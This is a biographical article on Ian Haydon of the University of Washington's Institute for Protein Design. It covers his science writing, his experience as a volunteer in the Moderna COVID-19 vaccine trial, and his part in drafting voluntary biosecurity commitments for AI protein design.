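# Ian Haydon: science communicator at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design

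## From biochemistry training to communications at the Institute for Protein Design

Ian Haydon is a science communicator who trained as a biochemist in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and went on to lead communications at the university's Institute for Protein Design. He has written about the institute's research, made illustrations that news outlets print with stories about it, and produced a podcast about the researchers. He also spoke to the press as a volunteer in an early trial of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, and later helped write voluntary rules for the use of AI in protein design.

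Designed proteins have begun to reach patients, and the methods used to design them raise safety questions that governments and laboratories are still trying to answer. Few people outside the field can read a protein design paper. Most learn about the subject through articles, pictures or interviews, so it matters how carefully the people who prepare these handle the claims.

### Proteins, protein design and the institute

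A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, and the shape determines what the protein can do. In the UC Davis alumni profile *Ian Haydon, ’12 B.S. in Biochemistry and Molecular Biology*, Haydon gives the example of antibodies, immune-system proteins whose structure lets them block viruses.

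Protein designers choose a shape or function and then look for a sequence of amino acids that will fold to produce it. Baker's group came to design through prediction. Ireland (2026) recounts in *‘I think the only limit is our imagination’* that the group wrote a program called Rosetta to simulate how short sequences fold, and soon realised that they could run it backwards, from a desired shape to a sequence.

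AI models now do much of this work. The institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA built the latest, RFD4-Proteina. It produces high-quality designs at five to ten times the rate of earlier methods, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *The Communal Brain Behind RFD4-Proteina* (2026). Researchers still have to make and test the proteins. During development, one change raised the model's scores on the standard computer tests, but experienced designers noticed that some of the resulting proteins contained overly long helices, or coiled stretches. The team found similar examples in the training data and filtered them out.

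The University of Washington set up the institute in 2012, and Baker directs it. According to its *IPD Annual Report 2023* (2023), the institute had more than 250 members and a research budget of $33 million at the end of 2023, and its spinout companies had raised over $1 billion. In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that uses nanoparticles from the institute. The institute describes the vaccine as the world's first computationally designed protein medicine.

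Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind. According to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Cracked the Protein Folding Code and Won a Nobel Prize*, they won for advances in computer-assisted protein design and structure prediction. Baker received his share for protein design.

### Education and laboratory research

Haydon began at Sierra College in Rocklin, California, and transferred to the University of California, Davis, where he earned a bachelor's degree in biochemistry and molecular biology in 2012. He had planned to study chemistry and biology until they led him to the brain. "I never really got there", he told UC Davis, because there was so much left to discover at the scale between atoms and brains. He worked in three laboratories as a student and stayed on after graduation as a junior specialist. He then worked as a research scientist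 on biofuels at Novozymes, a biotechnology company, before going to graduate school at the University of Washington. The UC Davis profile doesn't date these steps, but he was a graduate student by April 2017.

Haydon entered graduate school intending to earn a PhD, and SynBioBeta's *Ian Haydon*, a short biography dated 1 February 2018, describes him as pursuing one. He left with a master's degree. Live Forever Club's *Ian Haydon*, a 2021 profile on a longevity website, lists the degree's subject as biological physics, structure and design. UC Davis calls it an M.S. in biochemistry but also says he was studying biological physics, structure and design, so the two labels almost certainly describe one degree. The Baker Lab's *Former Graduate Students* lists him with an M.S., and he is one of very few people on the list without a doctorate.

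Haydon's fullest account of his own research is his master's thesis, *De novo protein fusions as platforms for enzyme design* (Haydon, 2019), which he submitted in 2018 with Baker as advisor and which the university's library released on 22 February 2019. It concerns the design of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Haydon explains that researchers were learning to design almost any protein structure they liked, but found it extremely hard to design functions as good as those in nature. He started with the TIM barrel, a ring of strands with helices packed around the outside, which nature uses as a frame for many different reactions. He designed new proteins that joined these barrels to other parts. The proteins stayed folded at high temperatures and in strong concentrations of chemicals that normally unravel proteins, and they tolerated many changes to their sequence.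 Haydon offered them as platforms for building enzymes, though he did not claim in the abstract to have built a working enzyme.

### First articles

Haydon told UC Davis that one of his "pet projects" in the first years of graduate school was to try as many careers outside the laboratory as possible. He went to a campus workshop on writing for general readers, and the editor who ran it was looking for story ideas.

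Haydon was researching antidotes to nerve agents at the institute when a chemical attack in Syria killed more than 80 people. He pitched the story and wrote it over a weekend, and The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, published it the following week. *Enzymes versus nerve agents* (Haydon, 2017) opens with the attack and then discusses enzymes that can break down hundreds of nerve agent molecules per second. Scientific American reprinted the essay and ran it again a year later, after a suspected chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma (editor's note to *Enzymes versus Nerve Agents*, Scientific American, 2017). Haydon says it was the first thing he ever wrote because he wanted to.

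For about a year he worked as a graduate student by day and wrote at night. By February 2018 he was also Special Advisor for Creativity and Science Communication at SynBioBeta, an organisation for the synthetic biology industry, and a Science Communication Fellow at the Pacific Science Center, a science museum in Seattle. His SynBioBeta biography lists work in Scientific American, Salon, RealClearScience and more than 30 other online outlets. Other sites reprint articles from The Conversation in full, as at least two did with his June 2017 article on influenza, so the number of outlets is a better measure of how widely his writing was distributed than of how much he wrote.

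### The comparison with antivirus software

The influenza article, *Designing antiviral proteins via computer could help halt the next pandemic* (Haydon, 2017), is a good example of how Haydon explains things because it rests on one comparison, to antivirus software. The comparison is in the article's closing sentence, and Live Science moved it into the headline of its reprint, *'Antivirus Software' That Protects Health Could Halt Next Pandemic*.

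Haydon begins by describing the influenza virus, which looks like a tiny ball covered in spikes and uses some of them to break into human cells. Antibodies prevent this by gripping the spikes with what he calls two sticky hands. The spikes mutate each year, and the antibodies lose their grip. A vaccine prompts the immune system to make new antibodies. The institute's researchers were trying to skip that step by modelling a protein on a computer so that its surface fitted the spike, making it in the laboratory and giving it directly to animals.

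Their newest protein, Tri-HSB.1C, had three binding sites because the spikes of influenza, Ebola and HIV each have three symmetric parts, and a protein with three sites can hold all three parts at once. It bound tightly to diverse strains of influenza and fully protected mice against a lethal infection, with very little weight loss. The team also coated paper strips with a protein that had three binding sites and used them to detect viral surface protein at very low concentrations. Haydon likened the strips to a pregnancy test.

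The software comparison quickly shows readers new to protein design that the work begins on a computer. It also shows that the protection comes from outside, as a program comes from outside the machine it protects, without the body having to mount a defence. *A Computationally Designed Hemagglutinin Stem-Binding Protein Provides In Vivo Protection from Influenza* (Koday, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) supports the second point, reporting protection that did not depend on the animal's immune response. Haydon concluded that such a drug could help people with weak immune systems, and that doctors could give it either some days before exposure or after infection.

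The comparison fails first on manufacturing and testing. A software company can copy a program at almost no cost and deliver it everywhere within hours, but someone has to show that a protein is safe and works in people, and then produce every dose. Haydon acknowledged this, telling readers that approval for human use, for any virus, was many years off. Baker has since made a similar point in an interview with GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. He said that designing proteins on a computer is real, but that a therapy needs "a lot more" than a protein that binds its target.

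Antivirus programs also check for a long list of threats, which their makers keep expanding. Tri-HSB.1C fits the influenza spike, and the researchers had to start a new design for Ebola with the same tools. The closest thing in the article to a software update is the yearly flu shot, which manufacturers revise as the virus changes. The designed protein was attractive because one version bound many strains.

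A patient's immune system may treat a designed protein as foreign and react against it. Researchers at the Institute for Protein Design knew of this problem, and a 2014 post listed in the institute's index describes their work on removing the protein segments that provoke such a reaction. Haydon writes that the designed proteins work independently of the immune system. That is true of how they block the virus, but he doesn't mention how the immune system might react to them.

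Haydon oversimplifies slightly when he says human antibodies have two hands. The most common kind in the blood has two binding sites, but another kind, IgM, has ten. This does not affect his narrower point that natural antibodies do not bind all three parts of a spike in the symmetric way the designed protein does.

Haydon is careful in the article about evidence and interests. He states that the animals were mice, including in the striking claim that one dose of an earlier designed protein outperformed ten doses of the flu drug Tamiflu. He describes the new work as done "here at" the institute, so readers could tell that he belonged to the organisation he was praising. He quotes Bill Gates at the beginning and the end, and discloses that the Gates Foundation funds protein design research at the university. He does not quote a scientist outside the project, who might have pointed out that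 results in mice may not carry over to patients. The first computationally designed protein medicine to win approval, SKYCovione, later turned out to be a vaccine, so it works through the immune system, which the antiviral proteins in the article were meant to bypass.

### Leaving research

In 2018 Haydon won a Mass Media Science & Engineering Fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which places scientists in newsrooms. He spent the summer at The Philadelphia Inquirer as what he called the paper's "resident nerd", and editors gave him the most technical stories. He had written mainly about biotechnology until then, but at the paper he covered particle physics, black holes and the opioid crisis. He found the pace of a daily newspaper "a little intimidating" after working in a laboratory.

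The fellowship led Haydon to give up his PhD. He told UC Davis that his scientific training helped him as a writer, but that he did not think he needed a doctorate to advance in science communication. He does not say he left because his research had gone badly, and he says he regrets none of his earlier moves, though he acknowledges that any career change brings "a little dose of fear". This account comes from an alumni magazine, which is likely to be sympathetic, but the dates support it: he began writing in spring 2017, more than a year before he gave up the degree.

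He returned to the subject on 6 February 2025 in *Inside the Nobel Prize*, an episode of the laboratory's podcast. The first half follows Baker to Stockholm for the award. In the second half, Haydon describes how he went from student in the laboratory to head of science communications at the institute, and why a scientist might step away from research to explain it.

### The job at the institute

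Haydon became science communications manager after the summer of 2018 and by 17 May 2019, when a trade magazine published an article under his name and the institute's. The exact date is not on public record. He described the job to UC Davis as finding interesting science hidden by jargon and translating it into "more approachable language".

In the May 2019 article *Biological Movement Designed on the Nanometer Scale*, Haydon (2019) reports on proteins that change shape when their surroundings turn acidic. He starts with a natural protein that readers may know, haemoglobin, which flexes as it picks up and releases oxygen. He then explains why a designed protein that moves would be useful. Bulky drugs often get stuck in endosomes, compartments whose acidity differs from that of the rest of the cell, and a protein that falls apart in acid can break them open. Finally, he explains the mechanism.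 The designers placed a component called histidine where the parts of the protein meet. In acid, histidine takes on a positive charge, and the parts no longer hold together. Haydon also made the article's illustration.

Like many press releases, the piece quotes only people who worked on the study, Baker and the lead researcher Scott Boyken. Boyken does caution that disrupting membranes can be toxic, and Haydon attributes to the researchers the hope that their proteins could rival viruses for delivering drugs. But a press office has no duty to seek a sceptic's view, and the magazine did not add one when it printed the text unchanged.

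Haydon's illustrations circulate separately from his articles. A February 2021 news item on coronavirus biosensors, shared by AIMBE, an American society for medical and biological engineering, included his drawing of a sensor binding to its target and lighting up. The drawing shows this event more clearly than any microscope does. Such an illustration gives readers an idea of the mechanism but is not evidence that the device works.

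Less is on record about his everyday dealings with reporters on the institute's behalf. The medical school has its own newsroom, and UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) directs journalists to Leila Gray there. Haydon spoke for himself in his best-known interviews, which were about the vaccine trial.

The Baker Lab Podcast is more about the researchers than their results. Sources differ on who runs it. The Baker Lab names Baker as host, and the notes to the Nobel episode list Haydon as co-host. The Northwest Science Writers Association says that Haydon leads every part of the show, including planning, hosting and editing. The credits on Audible for episodes from March 2025 onward list seven producers, with Haydon first.

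The episodes cover personal and professional setbacks that a press release would omit. Linna An talks about abandoning a research project after a year of frustrating experiments, and Arvind Pillai talks about academic rejection. Parisa Hosseinzadeh, a new professor with a newborn child, describes a stroke that left her unable to walk or talk. However, the institute makes the show and nearly all the guests are present or former members of Baker's circle, so listeners are unlikely to hear much criticism of the laboratory.

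UC Davis lists Haydon as "Science Communications Manager", the Baker Lab lists him as "Scientific Communications Manager", and an undated staff page of the Institute for Protein Design gives his title only as "Communications". That page still lists Lynda Stuart as executive director, so it predates the leadership changes of November 2025. Rosetta Commons' *Neil King named Deputy Director of UW’s Institute for Protein Design* (2025) reports that King became deputy director that month and that Lance Stewart, until then interim executive director, retired. The latest dated evidence of Haydon at the institute is the podcast credit of 1 October 2025. It is unconfirmed whether he still holds the post in December 2026.

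## Speaking to the press as a COVID-19 vaccine trial volunteer

In the spring of 2020 Haydon, by then a press officer at the university, was one of 45 volunteers in the phase 1 trial of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. He talked about it on CNN, CNBC and local news, and wrote two newspaper articles about it. He could add a description of what the vaccine felt like to the figures available from Moderna and the government scientists, and he had spent three years learning to explain such things to people outside a laboratory.

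### The trial and the first injection

A phase 1 trial is the first test of a drug or vaccine in people, done mainly to find out which doses are safe. In this trial, healthy adults aged 18 to 55 in Seattle and Atlanta received two injections four weeks apart. The plan was for 15 people to receive 25 micrograms each time, 15 to receive 100 and 15 to receive 250, according to *Hopeful results from phase 1 Moderna COVID vaccine trial*, in which CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, summarised the published results. Researchers began with the lower doses and opened the highest-dose group only after following the earlier volunteers for a week. The trial could measure side effects and antibodies, but because nobody received a placebo, it could not show whether the vaccine prevented disease.

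Haydon heard about the trial when a colleague who designs vaccines posted the sign-up form on Slack. The clinic phoned eleven days later. Before his first injection, he told MIT Technology Review that he saw three kinds of risk: a severe allergic reaction, antibodies that could make the disease worse, and something unforeseen. Clinicians had told him that one in three recipients of similar vaccines had pain severe enough to disrupt the rest of their day. The trial paid about $100 a visit.

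He received 250 micrograms on 8 April. Within hours he was writing about it for The Washington Post, in an article that also ran in the Star Tribune as *I just got a shot of a coronavirus vaccine* (2020). Haydon explains that older vaccines usually put a weakened germ, or part of one, into the body, while this one carries genetic instructions, called messenger RNA or mRNA, that some of the body's own cells use to make a single protein of the virus. The immune system should then produce antibodies against that protein. He tells readers that the technology had never led to a licensed vaccine and might never do so, and that the pain, fatigue and headaches in earlier studies could be severe. He had a bad reaction himself four weeks later.

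The article identifies Haydon as an employee of the University of Washington and does not name the institute. He had told MIT Technology Review that 35 people at the institute were doing vaccine work at the time. Readers might have liked to know this, though someone whose colleagues are working on a rival vaccine has little reason to promote Moderna's.

### The second dose

Haydon had his second injection on Tuesday 5 May. *He had a severe reaction to Moderna Covid-19 vaccine* (2020), published by the medical news site STAT on 26 May, gives his full account of what followed. On the night of the injection he had chills, and by 1:30 a.m. his temperature was 103.2°F (39.6°C). He was nauseous and his muscles hurt. He went to urgent care before dawn and then returned home, where he vomited and fainted. The fever faded that evening. Haydon said he had never felt so ill, but that he was not afraid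 for his long-term health and did not regret enrolling.

In a first-person account from that summer, *Ian Haydon, on the trial and error of being injected*, he said he put off calling the trial's 24-hour number, partly because he was wondering what his symptoms would mean for the vaccine. His partner called instead. One of the doctors told him that night that a phase 1 trial depends on volunteers reporting symptoms like his. Haydon had explained the trial's purpose in a national newspaper a month earlier, but he still felt some reluctance to report symptoms that might count against the vaccine.

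All 14 people who received a second 250-microgram dose had some whole-body symptom, and three had at least one that was severe. The highest fever in the published results was 39.6°C, which matches Haydon's account.

News reports gave the number of severe reactions as three or four, depending on whether they counted only those that affected the whole body. STAT reported four, including three whole-body reactions. The fourth, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Moderna shares positive early results of NIAID-led COVID-19 vaccine study*, was severe redness around the injection site in one person in the 100-microgram group. All three whole-body reactions followed the second dose at 250 micrograms. None of the four counted as "serious", a separate label that regulators use for events such as a hospital admission or a threat to life.

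On 18 May Moderna announced that its phase 2 trial would test only 50 and 100 micrograms, and the company took the 100-microgram dose into phase 3. Penny Heaton, who led the Gates Medical Research Institute, wrote that the highest dose had caused severe side effects without appearing to work better than 100 micrograms, CIDRAP reports. Supply also mattered, because lower doses would stretch limited stocks, as Moderna's Tal Zaks pointed out in Science News' *Moderna’s COVID-19 vaccine stimulates an immune response in people*. Reactions like Haydon's therefore seem to have been only one of the reasons for lowering the dose.

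The lower doses also had side effects, although KIRO 7 (2020), a Seattle television station, contrasted Haydon with low-dose volunteers who it reported had none. Seven of the 13 people who had a second 25-microgram dose reported whole-body symptoms, as did all 15 who had a second 100-microgram dose.

### When to talk about side effects

Haydon gave television interviews between his reaction and the STAT article. On 18 May, the day Moderna released its first results, he told CNBC that he had felt "crummy" after the second injection. That evening, CNN's *Erin Burnett Outfront* (2020) announced an interview with a volunteer who had just had a second dose, probably Haydon. KIRO 7 quotes him telling CNN about "a bit of a rough go" with fever and nausea that lasted a day. He said this on a Monday night, either 18 or 25 May based on the page's other details.

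Either date falls before 26 May, so STAT was slightly wrong to report that he had not brought up the side effects before. He had mentioned a fever but held back how high it went, his visit to urgent care and his fainting.

He told STAT that he had kept quiet out of "an abundance of caution". He expected the story to frighten some people and did not want it to feed hostility to vaccines. He decided to speak because he had come to worry that people desperate for a vaccine would push it to market whatever the consequences.

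The day after the STAT article, *One of the people in a phase 1 coronavirus vaccine trial* (2020), on the opinion blog Hot Air, pointed out that "crummy" understated what had happened to Haydon. It did not accuse him of deceit, and it reported his view that the trial had done its job. Two people quoted in Science's *Fever, Aches From Pfizer, Moderna Jabs Aren’t Dangerous but May Be Intense* (2020), neither of them discussing Haydon's interviews, made a stronger case for candour. Luke Hutchison, a volunteer in a later Moderna trial, complained that nobody had prepared him for how severe the symptoms could be. Bernice Hausman, an expert on vaccine controversies, argued that people warned of a strong but temporary fever are more likely to feel they are being told the truth.

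In Haydon's defence, the trial's doctors knew everything from the first night, and they were the people who needed to know. Moderna had dropped the 250-microgram dose eight days before the STAT article and had disclosed the three severe reactions at that dose the same day he appeared on CNBC, so his silence did not hide a safety problem from the public. One volunteer's bad night can mislead people who don't know how many others had one, and nobody owes the public their medical details. But Haydon had agreed to tell viewers how he felt, and "crummy" understated a night that took him to urgent care. He could have said that he had reacted strongly and would leave the details until the trial published its results. His job was explaining science, and he corrected the understatement himself within about a week.

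Haydon later wrote that he worried about anti-vaccine activists twisting his story. In February 2021 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an anti-vaccine campaigner, told the media-rating company NewsGuard that one in five people in the high-dose group had been "gravely injured". *An Absolute Dictator* (Brill, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) traced the figure to the three severe reactions among 14 people, and answered it partly with Haydon's statement to STAT that he felt better within a few days. Kennedy had cited trial data that would have been public even if Haydon had never spoken, so in this case Haydon's openness helped the fact-checkers more than it helped Kennedy.

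Haydon continued to argue for vaccination, and used his reaction as part of his case. He compared vaccine testing to walking over thin ice, where you test each step, change direction when you find a crack, and never close your eyes and sprint. The comparison suits a trial that raises the dose in stages. He also played down his illness by remarking that too much Tylenol can make you sick too. That comparison works less well, because an overdose of Tylenol can destroy the liver.

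In May, Haydon told CNN it was unclear whether his antibodies would be of any use. By November, Moderna had reported that its vaccine was about 95% effective, and he told Science that his rough day was "a small price to pay". Some people who received the lower dose also had rough days. In Moderna's large trial, 9.7% of participants reported severe fatigue, although fewer than 2% of those who received either Moderna's or Pfizer's vaccine had a severe fever.

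### The argument for human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a germ to test whether a vaccine protects them. Before his first injection, Haydon told MIT Technology Review that he did not know whether such a trial would be responsible for COVID-19, but that he was willing to listen to the argument. A month later, Haydon (2020) argued for one in *I got an experimental COVID-19 vaccine*, an article in The Boston Globe. He wrote that he would volunteer under certain conditions and had signed up with 1DaySooner, a group recruiting volunteers. The article is dated 5 May, the day of his second injection, so he appears to have finished it before he fell ill.

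Haydon's first argument for challenge trials is that they are faster. In an ordinary trial, vaccine and placebo recipients go about their lives while researchers wait months to see which group catches the disease more often. A challenge trial removes that wait and needs only about 100 people. Haydon reasons that shortening testing by even one day could save many lives.

That follows only if testing is what delays the vaccine. Carlos del Rio, an investigator on the Moderna trial, told CNN that even with approval by January, manufacturers would have to make millions or billions of doses. He expected the public to wait until the summer of 2021. Companies can start production before the results arrive, at the risk of having to throw the doses away, but Haydon doesn't discuss this.

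He addresses the risk to volunteers by pointing out that more than 6,500 people had already taken part in challenge studies of other diseases. He admits that this precedent has a weakness, because doctors can cure malaria but had little to offer against COVID-19. He would exclude pregnant women and the people most likely to die, and keep volunteers in strict isolation to protect everyone else.

He says least about consent. He acknowledges that some people think the danger makes informed consent impossible, and calls it a judgement call. But volunteers can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured. In July 2020, the Los Angeles Times noted in *Can a COVID-19 vaccine be tested without violating test subjects’ human rights?* that doctors did not yet understand the long-term effects of infection. Stephen Thomas, an infectious disease specialist who had himself volunteered for a malaria challenge,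 doubted that doctors could reliably rescue a volunteer who became very ill. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan replied that waiting also costs lives, and wanted to keep challenge trials in reserve in case the first ten vaccines failed.

Haydon set three conditions for taking part. The US Food and Drug Administration had to approve the trial. The organisers had to decide in advance what they would do with each possible result, including partial protection. And laboratory tests had to show that his body was already making antibodies that could block the virus.

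The second condition is the most useful, because a partial result could leave researchers needing an ordinary trial anyway. The third protects Haydon but would not work as a general rule. As the Los Angeles Times pointed out, many volunteers in a challenge trial would receive a placebo and be exposed to the virus without a vaccine. Haydon was offering to join the safer group. The hardest ethical question concerns the volunteers given a placebo, and his article doesn't mention them.

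Ordinary testing turned out to be fast because the virus was spreading so widely that infections soon accumulated. Moderna began its 30,000-person phase 3 trial in July 2020 and had a first result in November. The vaccine was 94.1% effective at preventing symptomatic disease, according to NIH's *Peer-reviewed report on Moderna COVID-19 vaccine publishes* (2020).

The first COVID-19 challenge study, led by Imperial College London, began only in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. It aimed to find a dose of virus that would infect people safely, not to test a vaccine. Researchers gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated adults aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. This somewhat supports Haydon's view that young, healthy volunteers would probably recover, though 36 people are far too few to rule out a small risk of death. To speed up the first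 vaccines, researchers would have had to start preparing such a study much earlier.

### The 2021 booster study

In 2021 the trial team gave Haydon another injection, one of the first COVID-19 boosters. He told KING 5, another Seattle television station, that nobody yet knew whether people would need boosters. The station told viewers that, thanks to volunteers like Haydon, people would know boosters were safe if they needed them. A small early study can detect common reactions, but detecting rare ones takes far more people. KING 5 also reported that Haydon had not known he was in the high-dose group, although he had said in The Washington Post on the day of his first injection that he was. By the time he learned that the vaccine worked, more than six months had passed since his own doses, and he did not know whether the protection lasted that long.

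## Helping to write voluntary rules for AI protein design

By the autumn of 2023, AI had improved the speed and accuracy of some of the institute's design work at least tenfold. The same AI tools might help someone make a harmful protein, by accident or on purpose. Haydon, who had spent about five years explaining the institute's science, helped to write voluntary rules for the scientists who build these tools. He then explained the rules to reporters.

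### The Seattle summit

The institute held a meeting on the subject in Seattle on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The guests included protein scientists from around the world and representatives of companies, funders and the White House science office, according to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*. Specialists in cybersecurity, emergency response and the safety of DNA manufacturing also came.

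Afterwards the institute announced that it would join a wider effort to develop voluntary guidelines, which might include an obligation to report research practices that raise concern. Within days President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the White House promised strong new standards for DNA synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on orders and customers. The federal government was therefore working on screening before the scientists published their rules.

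### Baker and Church's proposal to record synthetic DNA

In January 2024 Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed in the journal Science that manufacturers should keep a record of all the DNA they make. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024), an article in EMBO Reports, describes the plan. If a dangerous protein appeared, investigators could use the records to trace it to its source, and the records might deter people from making one. Baker and Church wanted every country to follow this practice and wanted it to cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A machine would have to authenticate each new sequence cryptographically before making it, and encryption would protect the stored sequences.

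When Hunter asked Baker for comment, Baker referred him to Haydon, whom the article wrongly calls "Head of Lab". Haydon argued that a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until someone physically makes it. He called checks at that point "the most practical way to catch potential mistakes" and to stop people who mean harm. He said the checks would need standard procedures and international cooperation.

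Haydon is right about where the harm begins, but that doesn't determine where all the safeguards should go. Nicole Wheeler, who develops screening tools at the University of Birmingham, told Hunter that a government could make its own DNA without using a company that screens. To deter governments, she preferred controls on the design tools. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported laws that require screening, but warned that a harmful design published online stays available everywhere. Margaret Kosal, a biosecurity specialist at Georgia Tech, expected US rules to depend on federal research funding and so fall mainly on universities, which she thought probably didn't pose most of the risk.

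None of the three opposed screening. Their objections limit what it can achieve, and Haydon had called it practical, not complete.

### One protein and ten commitments

The scientists published their rules on 8 March 2024 at a protein design conference in Boston. Ten people prepared the text, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (Carter, Curtis, Emerson and colleagues, 2024). They included Haydon and Lynda Stuart, then the institute's executive director, as well as people from universities, a vaccine funder and a biosecurity charity. The ten share credit, so no particular sentence can be attributed to Haydon, although his remark to Hunter about physical production closely follows one in the statement.

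The statement contains ten commitments. Suppose that a laboratory wants to design a protein that blocks a new strain of influenza.

Signatories promise to do research that benefits society, to avoid research likely to cause harm, and to support the response to disease outbreaks. Developing an influenza treatment fits all three promises. The laboratory begins on a computer, using an AI model to produce candidate proteins. If the model's developers have signed, they have promised to look for safety risks in the software, fix any meaningful ones they find, limit the release of a model whose risks they can't fix, and help improve the methods for finding such risks. No commitment specifically requires the laboratory to assess each protein before ordering the DNA for it.

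Next, the laboratory picks its best candidates and orders DNA that encodes them. Signatories promise to buy only from companies that follow the industry's standard screening practices. These companies typically compare each order with a database of worrying sequences, and their staff ask questions if they find a close match. Signatories also promise to help improve screening, which can miss some AI-designed proteins, as Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues (2026) warn in *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*.

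When the DNA arrives, the laboratory usually puts it into cells, which make the protein, and then tests whether the protein blocks the virus. The commitments add no new rules for these experiments, though signatories promise to report concerning research practices and to be open about the benefits and risks of their work. The two remaining commitments are to review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings and to revise the commitments as needed.

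The promise about buying DNA is the easiest to check, because laboratories have invoices for their purchases. It is much harder to tell whether a developer has looked for "all meaningful" risks in a model.

Carter and colleagues did not include Baker and Church's proposal. The signatories promise to use and improve screening, but not to press for a record of every sequence. Later that month, Haydon called for "screening and logging" in EMBO Reports, which went further than the statement he had helped write. In *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, the institute also supports screening and logging for all synthetic DNA.

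### The signatures

The number of signatories grew quickly. On the day of publication, Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported more than 90, and GeekWire (2024), a Seattle technology news site, soon updated its version of the story to more than 100. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* reported 154. That may be too high, because it named Yann LeCun and Raj Panjabi, who are listed elsewhere as supporters. Anyone could become a supporter, but only active developers of the technology could sign. The institute counted over 170 signatories in 2024, and the statement's list had 186 on 24 April 2025.

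No Google DeepMind researchers were on the list at first, but two were by then. People signed for themselves, not for their employers. Haydon, who was not a developer, is on neither list.

He also wrote the text on which UW Medicine based its press release, *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The release is frank about the danger and mentions bioweapons. It doesn't mention that nobody would enforce the pledge or that Haydon had helped draft the rules, both of which GeekWire reported.

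### Asilomar as a model

GeekWire compared the drafting of the statement to the 1975 Asilomar conference. "That was our explicit model for the summit we hosted in October," Haydon replied.

At Asilomar, in California, about 140 people met to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. Leading researchers had called for a pause in some of these experiments the year before. Those at the meeting agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the danger, but that scientists should put off the riskiest. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and laboratories that ignored them could lose that funding.

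Asilomar is a good model for the meeting. In both cases, scientists who worked with a new technology tried to agree on precautions before a disaster happened. But the protein designers did not pause any work. They wrote that the benefits of current tools far outweighed the potential for harm.

The scientists at Asilomar were mostly concerned with accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, while the 2024 rules are also meant to prevent deliberate misuse. Scientists can avoid accidents by following agreed precautions, but someone who wants to make a weapon won't sign a pledge. DNA companies can still stop that person by screening orders, which is a good reason for the statement to emphasize screening.

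Voluntary rules can also gain force later, as the Asilomar recommendations did through funding. Something similar happened with DNA orders on 29 April 2024, less than two months after the statement. The White House released a framework that required federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The statement probably contributed little to this, since the White House had promised screening standards the previous October.

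### Putting the commitments into practice

GeekWire asked whether the statement would have any effect, given that the organisers did not plan to enforce it. "Implementation is the next and most important step," Haydon answered. He expected researchers to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers.

These are the right partners because they have powers that the signatories lack. A journal, for example, could refuse papers from laboratories that buy unscreened DNA. Carter and colleagues suggest a publication requirement of this kind as one way to carry out the commitments, but each signatory may choose whatever methods seem appropriate. The commitments set no deadlines, and signatories don't have to report on their progress. The education company DeepLearning.AI complained in *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* that the commitments were "long on general principles and relatively short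 on concrete actions".

That criticism is fair, though far fewer people might have signed a stricter text. The drafters had less than five months between the summit and publication, and they wanted scientists in many countries to agree. Haydon at least acknowledged in his answer that signing was not enough.

Some evidence about implementation came nine months later, in December 2024, when four people associated with Rosetta Commons sent the US government a comment on the safety of AI models for chemistry and biology. Rosetta Commons is a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that grew out of Baker's Rosetta software. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) found no common method for checking such models for risk, and no case in which developers had decided in advance what result would make them act. They found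 four models whose developers had made some effort, for instance by consulting outside experts or by leaving certain virus data out of training. Developers could keep their promise to evaluate software, but each had to decide what a good evaluation was. Haydon was not named as a preparer of the comment, but Samuel Curtis, who was, had also helped write the community statement.

### Rules made for language models

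Haydon told GeekWire that each kind of AI has its own benefits and risks. He said rules that work for large language models "won't necessarily apply in domains like chemistry or molecular biology".

Curtis and colleagues give good reasons to agree. Testers often check a language model by asking for dangerous information and seeing whether it refuses. But a protein model receives sequences or the positions of atoms, which do not reveal the user's intent. It must also predict structures accurately to be useful, so a model that withheld some of them would fail at its main job. Limits based on computing power also work badly, because some small protein models outperform much larger ones.

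The separation is not complete, however. A language model can write the instructions that run a protein design tool, so a person may need less skill to use the tool. Curtis and colleagues thought this would make little difference to a knowledgeable attacker, citing a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, mostly repeated existing tutorials and made mistakes. That evidence is now badly out of date. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter from June 2026, states that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities.

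Haydon's point still holds for tests of the models. It matters less for DNA screening, because a company can check an order without knowing which kind of AI, if any, produced the sequence.

### Scientists' doubts about restrictions

The comment to the government also included a survey. The organisers showed a link to it at a conference in Denmark in November 2024, and later shared it online with the wider Rosetta Commons community. Between 51 and 54 people answered the main questions, most of them in Europe.

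About half of respondents had seen at least one published article whose safety implications worried them. Respondents differed widely on whether safety concerns sometimes justify limiting access to a protein design tool, but most did not believe the reasons developers had given for limiting it. Some scientists suspected commercial motives. For instance, Google DeepMind had withheld part of its AlphaMissense model on safety grounds, and some doubted that safety was the only reason.

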